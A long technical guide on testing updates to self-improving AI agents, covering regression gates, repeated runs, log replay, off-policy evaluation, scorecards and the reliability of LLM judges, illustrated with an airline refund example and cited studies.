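Total accuracy can rise even when accuracy on one type of case falls sharply, as an experiment in *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. *Trace2Policy* revises written decision rules by studying the errors that a language model makes when following them. One task was to decide whether a statement is hearsay, roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. After the first revision, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on 64 cases rose from 85.9% to 87.5%, a gain of one case. On the 14 cases in which the statement was offered for a purpose other than proving it true, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1%,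 or from 13 correct answers to 8. The revised rules had led the model to label statements as hearsay when they were not. Two other models lost even more accuracy on these 14 cases, and the total still rose for one of them.

#### Repeating the runs

With one run per version, the team can't tell which of the airline's five broken cases the rule actually broke. It can run each of the 14 changed cases ten more times with each version. It should exclude the original results, because it used them to choose the cases. If the incumbent succeeds all ten times on a case and the candidate never does, the rule almost certainly broke it. If they succeed six and five times, the case was already unreliable without the rule.

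To estimate the overall gain, the team has to repeat all 100 cases. Ten runs of each version give 2,000 results, but there are still only 100 different cases. Feeding the results into McNemar's test as 1,000 separate pairs would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The team can instead work out, for each case $i$, the difference $d_i$ between the two versions' success rates, and then calculate the average and its standard error:

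$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With the mix of reliable and unreliable cases assumed earlier, noise alone gives the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Averaging ten runs of each version reduces this to 1.0, so noise would seldom produce a gain of 4 points. Extra runs make the result on these 100 cases more certain, but reducing the uncertainty about other requests requires adding cases.

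Skipping repeat runs is a common mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a statistical test correctly described two observed runs but could not establish that the methods behind them differed, because there were too few runs to show how much each method's results vary.

#### Errors that belong together

McNemar's test also assumes that the changed cases are independent. At the airline, the nine fixed cases might be nine versions of the same broken-leg request, in which case they provide little more evidence than one case would. A simple remedy is to group cases that share a cause and count each group once. A less crude option is to use a statistical model that allows for clusters.

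Zha and colleagues used such a model to compare automatically refined rules with the original ones on 139 cases. They ran the refinement three times from different random starting points and tested each set of rules with Claude Opus 4.6. The first set fixed 18 cases and broke 7 ($p = 0.043$), the second fixed 15 and broke 13 ($p = 0.85$), and the third fixed 23 and broke 9 ($p = 0.020$). Treating the results for each case as one cluster gave $p = 0.028$. Someone who saw only the second set's results would have concluded that the refinement did almost nothing.

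Clustering can also reveal a real fault. Suppose all five of the airline's broken cases involve fares that require a doctor's letter, and only eight of the 70 cases the incumbent passed involve such fares. If the five breaks were spread at random over the 70 cases, the chance of all five falling among those eight would be about 1 in 200,000. The team should discount this figure if it noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, since any five cases have something in common. But here the link to the rule is obvious, and a few repeat runs would show whether the fault is real. The team should not ignore the pattern just because the overall $p$ is 0.42.

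### What a clean result says about rare failures

Some failures are so costly that the team wants to see none at all. Suppose that it tests the candidate on $n$ requests and finds no wrongful refund. If the true rate of wrongful refunds were $r$, the probability of $n$ clean results would be $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

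A run of 100 clean cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. At 200 illness requests a month, that could mean six wrongful refunds a month. The team would need about 30,000 clean cases to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000. One failure in $n$ cases raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

Zha and colleagues give an equivalent formula, which shows that a team needs about 30 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs 10% of the time. Their own rounds of manual refinement used only 10 to 20 new cases each, which they acknowledge may miss rare errors. In the third round, they added a rule that told the agent to reject an appeal if the system showed a certain liability code. Accuracy fell from 90% in the fourth round to 70% in the fifth. The system displays the current code rather than the original, and the reviewer may have assigned that code during the review that the agent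 was trying to predict.

The $3/n$ limit holds only if the cases are independent random draws from the requests the agent will meet and the verifier detects every failure. A regression suite doesn't meet the first condition, because somebody chose its cases for having gone well or for looking dangerous. Running 100 cases 300 times each doesn't produce 30,000 independent cases. A team that wants to state a failure rate needs a separate random sample of recent requests, and should report the handpicked dangerous cases one by one. Even a random sample represents past customers, so it won't include people who have since learned that mentioning an illness gets them a refund.

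### What a strict gate costs

*Trace2Policy* contains evidence both for and against regression gates. Its main application is at a Chinese parcel carrier, where staff review appeals about liability for damaged parcels. For each appeal, the agent chooses an action (approve or reject) and a category. Zha and colleagues refined the agent's rules over eight rounds, ending with 62 rules. A practitioner then replaced these with a four-rule decision tree without testing the change on stored cases.

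Zha and colleagues put the resulting loss at 9 to 11 points, though their averages for five models imply a slightly wider range. On 111 cases, accuracy was 66.8% with the new rules, 78.9% with the old ones and 70.3% with no rules. On 40 held-out cases, it was 67.5% with the new rules and 75.1% with the old. The held-out loss of 7.6 points is probably the fairer estimate, because the old rules had been refined on the 111 cases. The effect also varied by model. With the new rules, MiniMax rejected only 2 of the 31 appeals it should have rejected, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the held-out cases than it had with the old rules. Comparing the old and new rules on the 111 cases would very likely have stopped this redesign.

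The other result comes from the automated version of the refinement. After each round of changes, a gate reran the previous round's 15 cases and undid the changes if accuracy on the action had dropped by more than 2%. Zha and colleagues ran the procedure three times with the gate and three times without it, and tested the resulting rules on 139 held-out cases.

| | Action accuracy with gate | Action accuracy without gate | Category accuracy with gate | Category accuracy without gate |
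|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 46.5% | 50.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 80.6% | 45.3% | 50.4% |

The gate lowered category scores by about 5 points and made no difference to the action, so they switched it off in the configuration they call deployed. (One caption describes the gate as always on during refinement, which contradicts the appendices.) They report $p = 0.009$ for the category loss, but this pools several runs on the same 139 cases, so it may overstate the evidence.

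A gate with only 15 cases is bound to be noisy. Each case is worth 6.7%, so a net loss of one is enough to undo a whole round. Suppose that a harmless round of changes has a 5% chance of breaking each case and a 5% chance of fixing it, purely through noise. The gate would then undo the round about 32% of the time. It would undo a round that truly lowers the score by 10 points (15% broken, 5% fixed) about 72% of the time, and one that truly raises it by 10 points about 11% of the time. The gate also measured only the action, so it could discard changes that improved the categories. Zha and colleagues did not test whether either problem explains their result. The result is evidence against a small gate that measures one thing, but it tells us little about how a larger suite with repeated runs would perform.

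The gate in *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) accepts or rejects a candidate based on how many individual cases it fixes, how many it breaks, and whether the fixes are the kind the change was meant to achieve. In tests on tool use, it rejected one candidate that fixed 42 cases and broke 28, even though the number of cases passed would have risen by 14. The 28 were probably not just noise, since the eight accepted candidates broke between 2 and 5 cases each. But rejecting the candidate also meant losing its 42 fixes, at least until later candidates could recover some of them.

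Zhang also ran the process on WebArena with and without the gate, which rejected 42% of candidates. The accepted updates broke 18 cases in total with the gate and 95 without it. Zhang counted these on the same development set that the gate used for its decisions. Because the gate rejects candidates for breaking cases in that set, a low count there is expected. On separate test cases, the final agent scored 34.2% with the gate and 35.0% without it, so the gate did not improve the average score. Zhang mentions no repeated runs, so the 0.8-point gap could be noise. Zhang also does not report how many of the separate test cases broke.

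The strictest gate accepts an update only if no case in the suite fails. If an unchanged agent passes each of the airline's 70 regression cases 98% of the time, it has only a 24% chance of passing all of them in one run. With 300 such cases, the chance is about 0.2%. A team that adds a permanent test after every incident and tolerates no failures will eventually reject nearly every update, regardless of quality.

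Repeating the runs makes a strict gate more usable. If a case counts as broken only when at least two of three runs fail, the unchanged agent passes all 70 cases about 92% of the time. However, this rule makes the gate less sensitive to partial damage. If an update lowers the success rate on one case from 98% to 70%, the gate will flag that case only about 22% of the time. A team can also postpone the decision. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that can hold a release as well as promote it or roll it back, and a team could use the delay to rerun the doubtful cases.

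A rejected update may also be worth repairing. If the airline's five broken cases all involve fares that require a doctor's letter, the team can exclude those fares from the medical rule and will probably keep most of the nine fixes. It should then test the narrower rule on new cases too, because it used the old ones to write that rule.

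## When the replay set holds recordings instead of live tasks

A team can't always run both versions on live tasks. The airline may be unable to copy a partner's booking system, and it can't ask last year's customers to repeat their conversations. It can still use its traces for *log replay*, which scores a candidate's new decisions on the observations recorded in an old run. *Re-execution* runs the stored task again from its start, so the candidate's own actions determine what it observes next.

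### What a recording leaves out

Log replay works through a trace one step at a time. At each step, the test program shows the candidate everything the old agent had seen by then, and the candidate chooses its next action, but no tool carries it out. A verifier compares the choice with the recorded action, or checks it against a requirement such as "no refund on this fare without a letter". The program then discards the choice, adds the recorded action and response to the history, and moves on to the next step.

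Once a candidate acts differently from the incumbent, a recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Suppose that in one trace the incumbent asked for a doctor's letter, the customer sent it, and the incumbent paid. A candidate with the medical rule refunds at once, so the next recorded message, "here's the letter", answers a question the candidate never asked. In another trace, the incumbent paid without asking, and a repaired candidate now requests a letter. The customer might have sent one, given up, or admitted that she wasn't ill, but the trace doesn't show which because nobody asked her.

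A program that continues with the recording whatever the candidate does tests the candidate in situations that the incumbent created. Some measures also lose their meaning. For example, a replayed chat is as long as the old chat, however long the candidate would have made it. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones for self-driving cars, describes the same limitation for progress along a route. A replay can't show a trade-off between progress and safety, because the recorded drive fixes the progress.

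### Scoring one decision at a time

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) scores single decisions, so it never has to work out what would have followed an action that differs from the recorded one. Its agent improves a language model by looking for weaknesses in benchmark results, producing training data and retraining the model. One iteration takes about 12 hours on 64 GPUs, so rerunning old iterations to test every change to the agent would use a great deal of compute.

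When a failure keeps recurring, the system proposes several changes to the agent's harness (the prompts, skills, tools and memory rules around its model). Each candidate changes one part. The system gives it the original observations from logged decisions and checks each new decision against the original requirements and verifier. If $Q(H;\mathcal{R})$ is the share of decisions in a set $\mathcal{R}$ that pass under harness $H$, the candidate $\widetilde{H}$ must satisfy

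$$Q(\widetilde{H};\mathcal{R}_{\text{fix}}) - Q(H;\mathcal{R}_{\text{fix}}) \ge 0.1, \qquad Q(\widetilde{H};\mathcal{R}_{\text{reg}}) - Q(H;\mathcal{R}_{\text{reg}}) \ge -0.02.$$

The repair set $\mathcal{R}_{\text{fix}}$ contains the failure that prompted the change, and the regression set $\mathcal{R}_{\text{reg}}$ contains decisions that went well. The strictness of each threshold depends on the size of its set. With ten decisions in the repair set, one extra pass is enough to meet the threshold. With fewer than 50 in the regression set, a net loss of one means the change is rejected.

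This check suits faults that are visible in the decision itself. If the agent skips a validation step or proposes an experiment that has already failed, a reviewer can see the mistake without training a model. At the airline, replaying the opening of a case involving a fare that requires a doctor's letter would show immediately whether the candidate pays without one.

But testing single decisions can't show whether a sensible-looking training plan produces a better model, or whether a request for a letter drives the customer away. Stepping through a whole trace doesn't help much, because the program returns the candidate to the recorded path after every step, so the test can't show whether the candidate can recover from its own mistakes.

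In live iterations, the evolved harness had far fewer failures of five kinds than the initial one. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent's model, it averaged 42.3 across the seven tasks of PostTrainBench, which tests agents that train other models, compared with 35.7 for the benchmark's default harness. These results compare complete harnesses after many changes, so they don't show how often the replay check was right about an individual change.

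### Reweighting old runs

Statisticians also have a more ambitious use for recordings, called *off-policy evaluation*. It uses runs produced by one policy to estimate how well another would perform, where a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives the practical motive, which is that executing a bad policy to see how it does can be costly or dangerous.

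Suppose the incumbent refunds at once in 20% of illness cases and asks for a letter in 80%, while the candidate would refund at once in 60% and ask for a letter in 40%. Immediate refunds are rarer in the recordings than they would be under the candidate, so the airline counts each one three times (60/20) and each letter request as half (40/80). If immediate refunds score 0.5 on average and letter requests 0.9, the incumbent's average is 0.82, and the airline can estimate the candidate's at 0.66 without running it.

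For a run with $T$ steps, the weight is the product of these ratios:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded action at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the situation in which the old agent took it. Multiplying each run's score by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate that is correct on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

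This condition is called overlap. If the incumbent never asked for a letter in some situation, reweighting can't show how customers would have responded. When scores can't fall below zero, the missing actions add nothing to the estimate, so it comes out too low. The estimate is therefore conservative, but it gives no credit for a new action, even when adding that action is the whole purpose of the update.

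Even with overlap, long runs make these estimates unreliable. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) notes that their variance is exponential in the number of steps. Suppose the incumbent chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the candidate favours one of them by 60 to 40. The ratio at each step is then 1.2 or 0.8, so after 20 steps the weights range from 0.01 to 38. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 recordings of that length are about as informative as 456 fresh runs of the candidate, and 1,000 recordings of 100 steps are about as informative as 20.

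Agents that nearly always choose the same action in the same situation leave even less to work with, because one disagreement brings a recording's weight close to zero. If the candidate agrees with the recording 90% of the time at each step, independently, the share of 20-step recordings that match throughout is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

So about 120 of 1,000 recordings remain, or about five if each run has 50 steps. These are also the least useful recordings for judging the update. If each version always makes the same choice in a given situation, the remaining recordings are exactly those in which the update changed nothing, so the candidate's score on them must equal the incumbent's.

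### When replay gives the right answer

Log replay is provably sound in some settings. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, studied the choice of the main story on Yahoo's front page. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the algorithm sees some information about a visitor, picks one of $K$ articles, and learns only whether the visitor clicked on that article. The choice doesn't affect the next visitor, so a different choice would not have changed the later visits in the recording.

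Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to one group of visitors. The evaluator goes through these visits in order and runs the new algorithm on each one to get its pick. If the pick matches the article shown, the evaluator keeps the visit, counts any click, and updates the algorithm on it. Otherwise it skips the visit. With $K$ articles to choose from, a match occurs with probability $1/K$, so with about 20 articles, a log of 40 million visits leaves roughly 2 million.

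Li and colleagues prove that the visits kept in this way follow the same distribution as live traffic would. The proof assumes that visits are independent draws from one distribution and that the logged choices were uniformly random. (The method extends to other kinds of random choice, but then uses the data less efficiently.)

They also compared the estimates with live results, which few evaluations of this kind can do. The estimated click rates closely matched the live ones for individual articles and for a whole serving policy over ten days. They first had to count repeated views of the same article by the same user as one visit, because those views weren't independent. For algorithms that learned as they went, unrecorded editorial rules affected the live figures, but the algorithms' relative performance was largely the same live as in replay.

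In one of their counterexamples, which matters for self-improving agents, an algorithm commits permanently to a good or a bad article depending on the first visitor. Its expected score is 0.5, but every run scores either 0 or 1, however long the log. An evaluation method can therefore be right on average but badly wrong each time a team uses it on a system that learns during the test. Repeating the evaluation and averaging the results solves the problem in theory.

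### A gate with a statistical guarantee

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses reweighted recordings to decide whether to accept a new policy. The user chooses a minimum performance $\rho_-$, typically an estimate of the current policy's performance, and an error rate $\delta$. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find one promising candidate and keeps the rest for a single test. It accepts the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its average weighted score is at least $\rho_-$, and otherwise returns "no solution found". The probability of returning a policy that performs worse than $\rho_-$ is then at most $\delta$.

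The strictest guarantee comes from a bound that assumes nothing about how the weighted scores are distributed. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill, this version found improvements with 900 recorded runs, or 400 with a better search for candidates. A version that estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data needed as few as 50 runs, but its guarantee is only approximate. Measured error rates in Mountain Car stayed below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%, and Thomas and colleagues saw no errors in their other two test problems.

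The guarantee applies to one decision. For $k$ successive updates, the paper originally said the probability of at least one bad approval was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the limit for ten updates is 50%.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar gate for driving policies. The candidate takes over only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. If that estimate is too low by chance, a worse candidate can pass.

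A test that demands high confidence can also end up approving very few updates. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) used high-confidence policy improvement as a comparison and set the confidence at 10% or zero, probably because stricter settings would have left almost nothing to compare. Its own method instead makes the new policy copy the old one wherever the data are too sparse.

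Language agents rarely meet the assumptions behind any of these guarantees. The weights require the probability of each old action, but the airline's platform probably stores only what the agent did. Even a complete record of word probabilities wouldn't be enough. The agent can reach the same refund through very many chains of reasoning, and the probability of the refund is the sum over all of them. Agents that nearly always choose the same action also provide little overlap. To increase the overlap, the airline would have to randomise how it treats real customers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that users may not tolerate fully random choices.

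Thomas and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same, but the airline's customers, fares and tools change. Their method can use runs from several old policies if each run is labeled with the policy that produced it. A self-improving agent may change its rules every day, so its archive would need to record the exact version that produced each trace.

### What driving research found

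Researchers on automated driving have compared the two kinds of test directly. They call a test on recordings *open-loop* and a test in which the car's movements determine what happens next *closed-loop*. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) ask whether a planner that has learned from new driving logs is better than the one already in use, which is almost the same question that someone approving agent updates faces.

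They updated two planners with four training methods, each under three conditions, for 12 runs per planner. The open-loop test used 5,120 recorded samples and measured how far the planned path was from the path a human had driven. In the closed-loop test, the planner drove through 20-second scenarios in a simulator built from real logs, and 56 scenarios counted towards the comparison.

After the update, the planner PlanTF had lower open-loop error in six of the 12 runs but worse closed-loop scores in all 12. Over these runs, with other road users replaying their recorded movements, the updated planners failed 146 scenarios that the original had passed and passed 56 that it had failed.

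Li and colleagues also worked out which runs would have passed release gates based on the recordings. Two gates required a lower average error, on slightly different measures, and six of the 12 runs would have passed each one. Seven runs would have passed at least one of the two gates. All seven had lower closed-loop scores than the original planner, and for three of them the drop was too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios.

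A gate that relies on recordings can also reject a good update. In one run, the last training update increased the open-loop error by 1.56 metres on the scenarios outside the group it had trained on. In closed loop, the updated planner passed 13 more of those scenarios and still passed all the ones it had passed before.

The recordings were still useful. Across the PlanTF runs, changes in open-loop error and changes in driving score had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical order. The open-loop test also detected the runs in which the other planner had collapsed. Li and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests should be used to detect collapse and closed-loop tests to make the decision. The 12 runs are not independent, because they share a starting planner and a set of scenarios. The researchers also trained the original planner themselves, and the closed-loop tests ran in a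 simulator.

How well an open-loop test predicts driving performance depends on what it measures. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that distance from the human path barely predicted driving performance in published results for seven planners. The planner with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures they print give about −0.14, and neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few planners. They also cite an earlier result in which a simple network did extremely well at predicting recorded paths on a benchmark, using only the car's own speed and acceleration and no view of the road.

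A score that checks whether the planned path hits anything, leaves the road or makes too little progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The most cautious planner still ranked third on recordings but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to penalties for driving too slowly.

*DriveE2E* (2025) argues that open-loop tests have some value if the scenarios are difficult and varied enough, but still considers closed-loop tests essential. For the airline, this suggests a replay should check for unauthorised payments and missing questions rather than for similarity to the old agent's replies.

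*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons for the disagreement that apply equally to customer service. An open-loop test uses the situations an expert reached, often penalises valid alternatives, and leaves out how others would react. The size of the effect may differ in customer service, though, because a car makes many small corrections whose errors accumulate, while a service agent makes fewer, more distinct choices. The driving results therefore give reason to distrust approvals based only on recordings, but they can't be used to estimate how many would be wrong.

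### Restored systems, simulators and simulated customers

The most faithful alternative is to rerun the tasks on restored copies of the real systems, as in the regression suite. A booking system then responds to the candidate's actions with the same code that serves customers. The remaining errors come from whatever the copy leaves out. For example, the dummy payment account may never decline a card, and a copy of the bookings from March may not fit October's fare conditions.

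The team can also combine a recording with a live test. It replays the trace up to the point where the candidate first acts differently, restores the systems to their state at that point, and lets the candidate continue. This focuses testing on cases where the update matters. The method doesn't test whether the candidate would have reached that point by itself, so the team should also run some cases from the beginning.

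A simulator replaces the real system with a model of it, and errors in the model become errors in the score. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) gives this bias as the reason for preferring replay to a simulator built from logs. That advice makes sense for single, independent choices, but an agent whose actions change what happens next needs something to interact with.

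*ContinualDrive* illustrates how much the choice of simulator can matter. In one version, other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if the car under test is in their way. In the second, vehicles follow a simple formula for keeping their distance. One PlanTF update lowered the driving score by 0.150 in the first version and by 0.057 in the second. A gate that tolerated a drop of 0.1 would have rejected the update in the first version and accepted it in the second.

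In conversations, the simulator is the language model that plays the customer. Its instructions might be: "You have broken your leg, you want your money back, and you have a doctor's letter but will mention it only if asked." The simulated customer may be easier to deal with than a real one, which would make the agent look better than it is. It may answer every question fully, never lose patience, or fail to follow its instructions and mention the letter without being asked. It can also make the agent look worse than it is, for example by inventing a booking number.

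Simulated customers cannot answer some questions about the medical rule, because whoever writes them decides whether they lie about being ill. The test can show what the agent does when a healthy customer claims a broken leg, but not how many healthy customers will make that claim once they hear about the rule.

The airline can at least check its simulated customers against real ones, much as Li, Chu and colleagues checked their replay estimates against live traffic. It runs the incumbent with simulated customers on a random sample of past requests, then compares the simulated and real chats on how many customers sent a letter when asked, how many gave up, and how long the chats lasted. If 70% of real customers sent the letter but 98% of simulated ones do, the simulation misses most of the cases in which a customer is asked for a letter and doesn't send one.

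A close match would be encouraging, but it would cover only the kinds of conversation the incumbent has. If the candidate asks something the incumbent never asked, the archive contains no real answers to compare with the simulated ones. Shadow operation on live traffic doesn't fill this gap either, because customers never see the candidate's question. The airline eventually has to let the candidate question some customers to find out how they respond.

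## Judging the scorecard and the verifier behind it

After the airline runs its stored cases, somebody has to use the results to judge the medical rule. A scorecard can combine the results in a way that hides damage, and even a well-designed scorecard is useless if the verifier behind it can't distinguish good runs from bad ones.

### Laying out the scorecard

The team should set its thresholds before the test, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The table below continues the example of the 100 stored requests. We assume that repeat runs confirmed the five broken cases, and that in all five the candidate paid a refund without the doctor's letter the fare requires.

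| Measure | Incumbent | Candidate | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved correctly | 70 | 74 | The whole 95% interval for the gain lies above zero | Cannot decide (−3 to +11) |
| Old cases broken | – | 5 | At most 2 confirmed by repeat runs | Failed |
| Refunds without a required letter | 0 | 5 | None | Breached |
| Messages per chat | 9.0 | 7.5 | No more than 10 | Met |

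The third row is a hard limit, so no gain elsewhere can make up for a breach. Suppose the team instead used a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on requests resolved and 40% on chats without a wrongful refund. The incumbent would score 82.0 and the candidate 82.4, so the rule would go live. If the weights were 55% and 45%, the incumbent would win. The airline's refund policy would then depend on the team's choice of weights.

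The chats in the fourth row are shorter because the agent has stopped asking for the letter, which is not an improvement. A saving should count in an update's favour only once we know what caused it.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much a plain success rate can hide. They ran three models as customer-service agents on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The benchmark counts a run as a success if it meets the task's own criteria, mainly the right final state of the database. Cao and colleagues counted it only if it also passed six yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy correctly, and reported prices and dates as they appeared in the records. They multiply the results:

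$$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdots I_6$$

Here $U$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and each $I$ is 1 if the run passes that check and 0 otherwise. If any of these is 0, the whole product is 0.

| Agent (airline tasks) | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% |

On the retail tasks, the checks reversed the ranking of two models. Mistral beat Kimi on plain success, 68% to 61%, but Kimi led 27% to 16% with the checks applied. The checks could also reverse the ranking of two versions of one agent.

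GPT-5 was the judge for these checks, including those on its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes it had flagged and agreed with 94 to 95% of the flags, depending on the agent. Few of the flags were therefore false alarms, but this review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. They also acknowledge that their gate treats all violations as equally serious, so failing to answer a customer's question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised payment does.

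It is probably better to have only a few hard limits, because false alarms add up across checks as they do across the cases in a strict regression suite. The airline might set hard limits for payments and personal data, and give everything else a threshold with some tolerance.

Hard limits can also combine different kinds of evidence. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the first gate rejects any new skill that fails a format check, lowers the success rate when the agent reruns held-out tasks with it, or fails a language model's review for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. A second gate then adds the surviving skills one at a time and keeps each only if the whole set scores higher with it, which helps catch skills that are harmless alone but conflict with one another. The reruns used only 14 tasks, though, so a single task moves the success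 rate by about 7 percentage points.

### When the result is "cannot decide"

A confirmed breach of a hard limit is enough to reject the medical rule, so the airline doesn't need to know whether the gain of 4 points is real. If there had been no breach and no confirmed damage, the right verdict would have been that the test was inconclusive, and the incumbent would have stayed in place while the team added cases.

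*JusticeAxis* (2026), on an agent for legal judgments, separates missing evidence from evidence of failure. It estimates an interval for the reliability of each stored skill. Two failures only defer a decision, whereas 17 failures in 20 uses lead to a revision of the skill. This makes sense because a skill that works half the time will fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, but will fail at least 17 times in 20 only about once in 800. The system accepts a new version of the whole skill library only if the average gain is at least zero on each of three measures, so a gain on one can't offset a loss on another.

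Missing results need the same care. Wang and Qi found that when an infrastructure fault crashed a simulation, the benchmark software reported no error and still listed the run among the results, with an empty transcript and no score. Counting such a run as a failure would create a false regression. Dropping it is also risky, because the update itself might have caused the crash. The team should rerun these cases, leave them undecided if they crash again, and compare how often each version crashes.

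### Measuring the verifier

Every figure on the scorecard comes from a verifier. If that verifier is a language model reading chats, the team needs to know how often it is right. Wang and Qi define *verifier strength*, $\sigma$, as the Matthews correlation between a verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same runs. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

They tested a language model as judge on 80 runs from the airline part of τ²-bench (20 tasks with four runs each). The reference was a program that mainly checked whether the final database was correct. Their error rates imply these counts:

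| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference passes the run** | 30 | 8 |
| **Reference fails the run** | 4 | 38 |

Let $a$ be the correct passes (30), $d$ the correct fails (38), $b$ the wrongly passed runs (4) and $c$ the wrongly failed runs (8). Then

$$\sigma = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}} = \frac{30 \cdot 38 - 4 \cdot 8}{\sqrt{34 \cdot 38 \cdot 42 \cdot 46}} \approx 0.70.$$

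A judge that approves everything never fails a run, correctly or wrongly, so $d$ and $c$ are both zero. The numerator and denominator of the correlation are then zero too, and by convention the correlation counts as 0. That score is right because the judge's verdict never depends on the run.

The same judge can look good when measured by accuracy. Suppose the airline's agent handles 95 of 100 requests correctly. A judge that approves all of them is 95% accurate. A second judge catches four of the five failures but wrongly fails six good runs, so it makes seven errors and is 93% accurate. The second judge has a strength of 0.54, compared with 0 for the first, and is the only one of the two that could stop a bad update.

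Papers often report agreement as a percentage anyway. *EvoSpatial* (2026), on an agent that builds up skills for spatial reasoning, reports that its judge agrees with humans in 85.3% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the humans approved. *Skill Coverage* (2026) reports both raw agreement (88.6%) and Cohen's kappa (0.77), another measure that corrects for chance, for its judge. Together these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases.

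#### Errors that repeat

The judge's estimated strength is 0.70, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 1.00. That interval is very wide for 80 runs because the judge repeated its mistakes on the same tasks. All four wrongly passed runs came from one task, and the eight wrongly failed runs came from two. The evidence is therefore closer to three mistakes on 20 tasks than to 12 mistakes on 80 runs.

Verifiers with similar scores can also differ in which mistakes they make more often. A check that compared the agent's actions with a reference list scored 0.67, close to the judge's 0.70. But it wrongly passed 21% of the bad runs and wrongly failed 12% of the good ones, while the judge wrongly passed 10% and wrongly failed 21%. With so few tasks, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the judge is the safer choice for an acceptance gate, because only wrong passes let harmful updates through.

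Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on wrong passes where they could do serious harm. Showing that a judge wrongly passes no more than 5% of bad runs takes about 59 different tasks that the reference marks as failed, and the judge must catch every failure. Their own judge could be wrongly passing as many as 37% of bad runs.

#### The reference can be wrong too

Verifier strength measures how well a verifier agrees with the reference, even where the reference is wrong. If the airline's reference checks only that the booking was cancelled and the refund completed, a judge could agree with it perfectly and still approve every refund to a healthy customer.

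Even carefully built references contain errors. Cao and colleagues found tasks in τ-bench where the database check penalised a legitimate alternative that another check in the same benchmark accepted. They also found accidental successes, in which the simulated customer ended the chat in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried it out.

Where no program can check the outcome, people have to label a fixed set of runs, which is harder if the experts disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that when experts disagree, common ways of validating judges can select one that performs up to 34% worse than the judge other methods would select. For the airline, a written refund policy avoids much of this trouble.

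### How a judge can reverse a comparison

One might hope that a judge's errors cancel out because both versions face the same judge. They do so only if the judge makes the same kinds of error about both. If a version truly succeeds at rate $p$, and the judge wrongly passes a share $\alpha$ of bad runs and wrongly fails a share $\varphi$ of good ones, then the judge will report a success rate of

$$p(1-\varphi) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

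With the error rates Wang and Qi measured ($\alpha = 0.10$, $\varphi = 0.21$), a true improvement from 70% to 74% would appear as a smaller improvement, from 58.3% to 61.1%.

An update may also make the agent's failures harder to recognise. A candidate that confidently tells each customer "your refund is approved under our medical policy" may be wrong more often than the incumbent and still sound right. If its true success rate is 66% and the judge wrongly passes 30% of its bad runs, the judge will score it at 62.3%. The candidate then appears to be 4 points better than the incumbent when it is actually 4 points worse.

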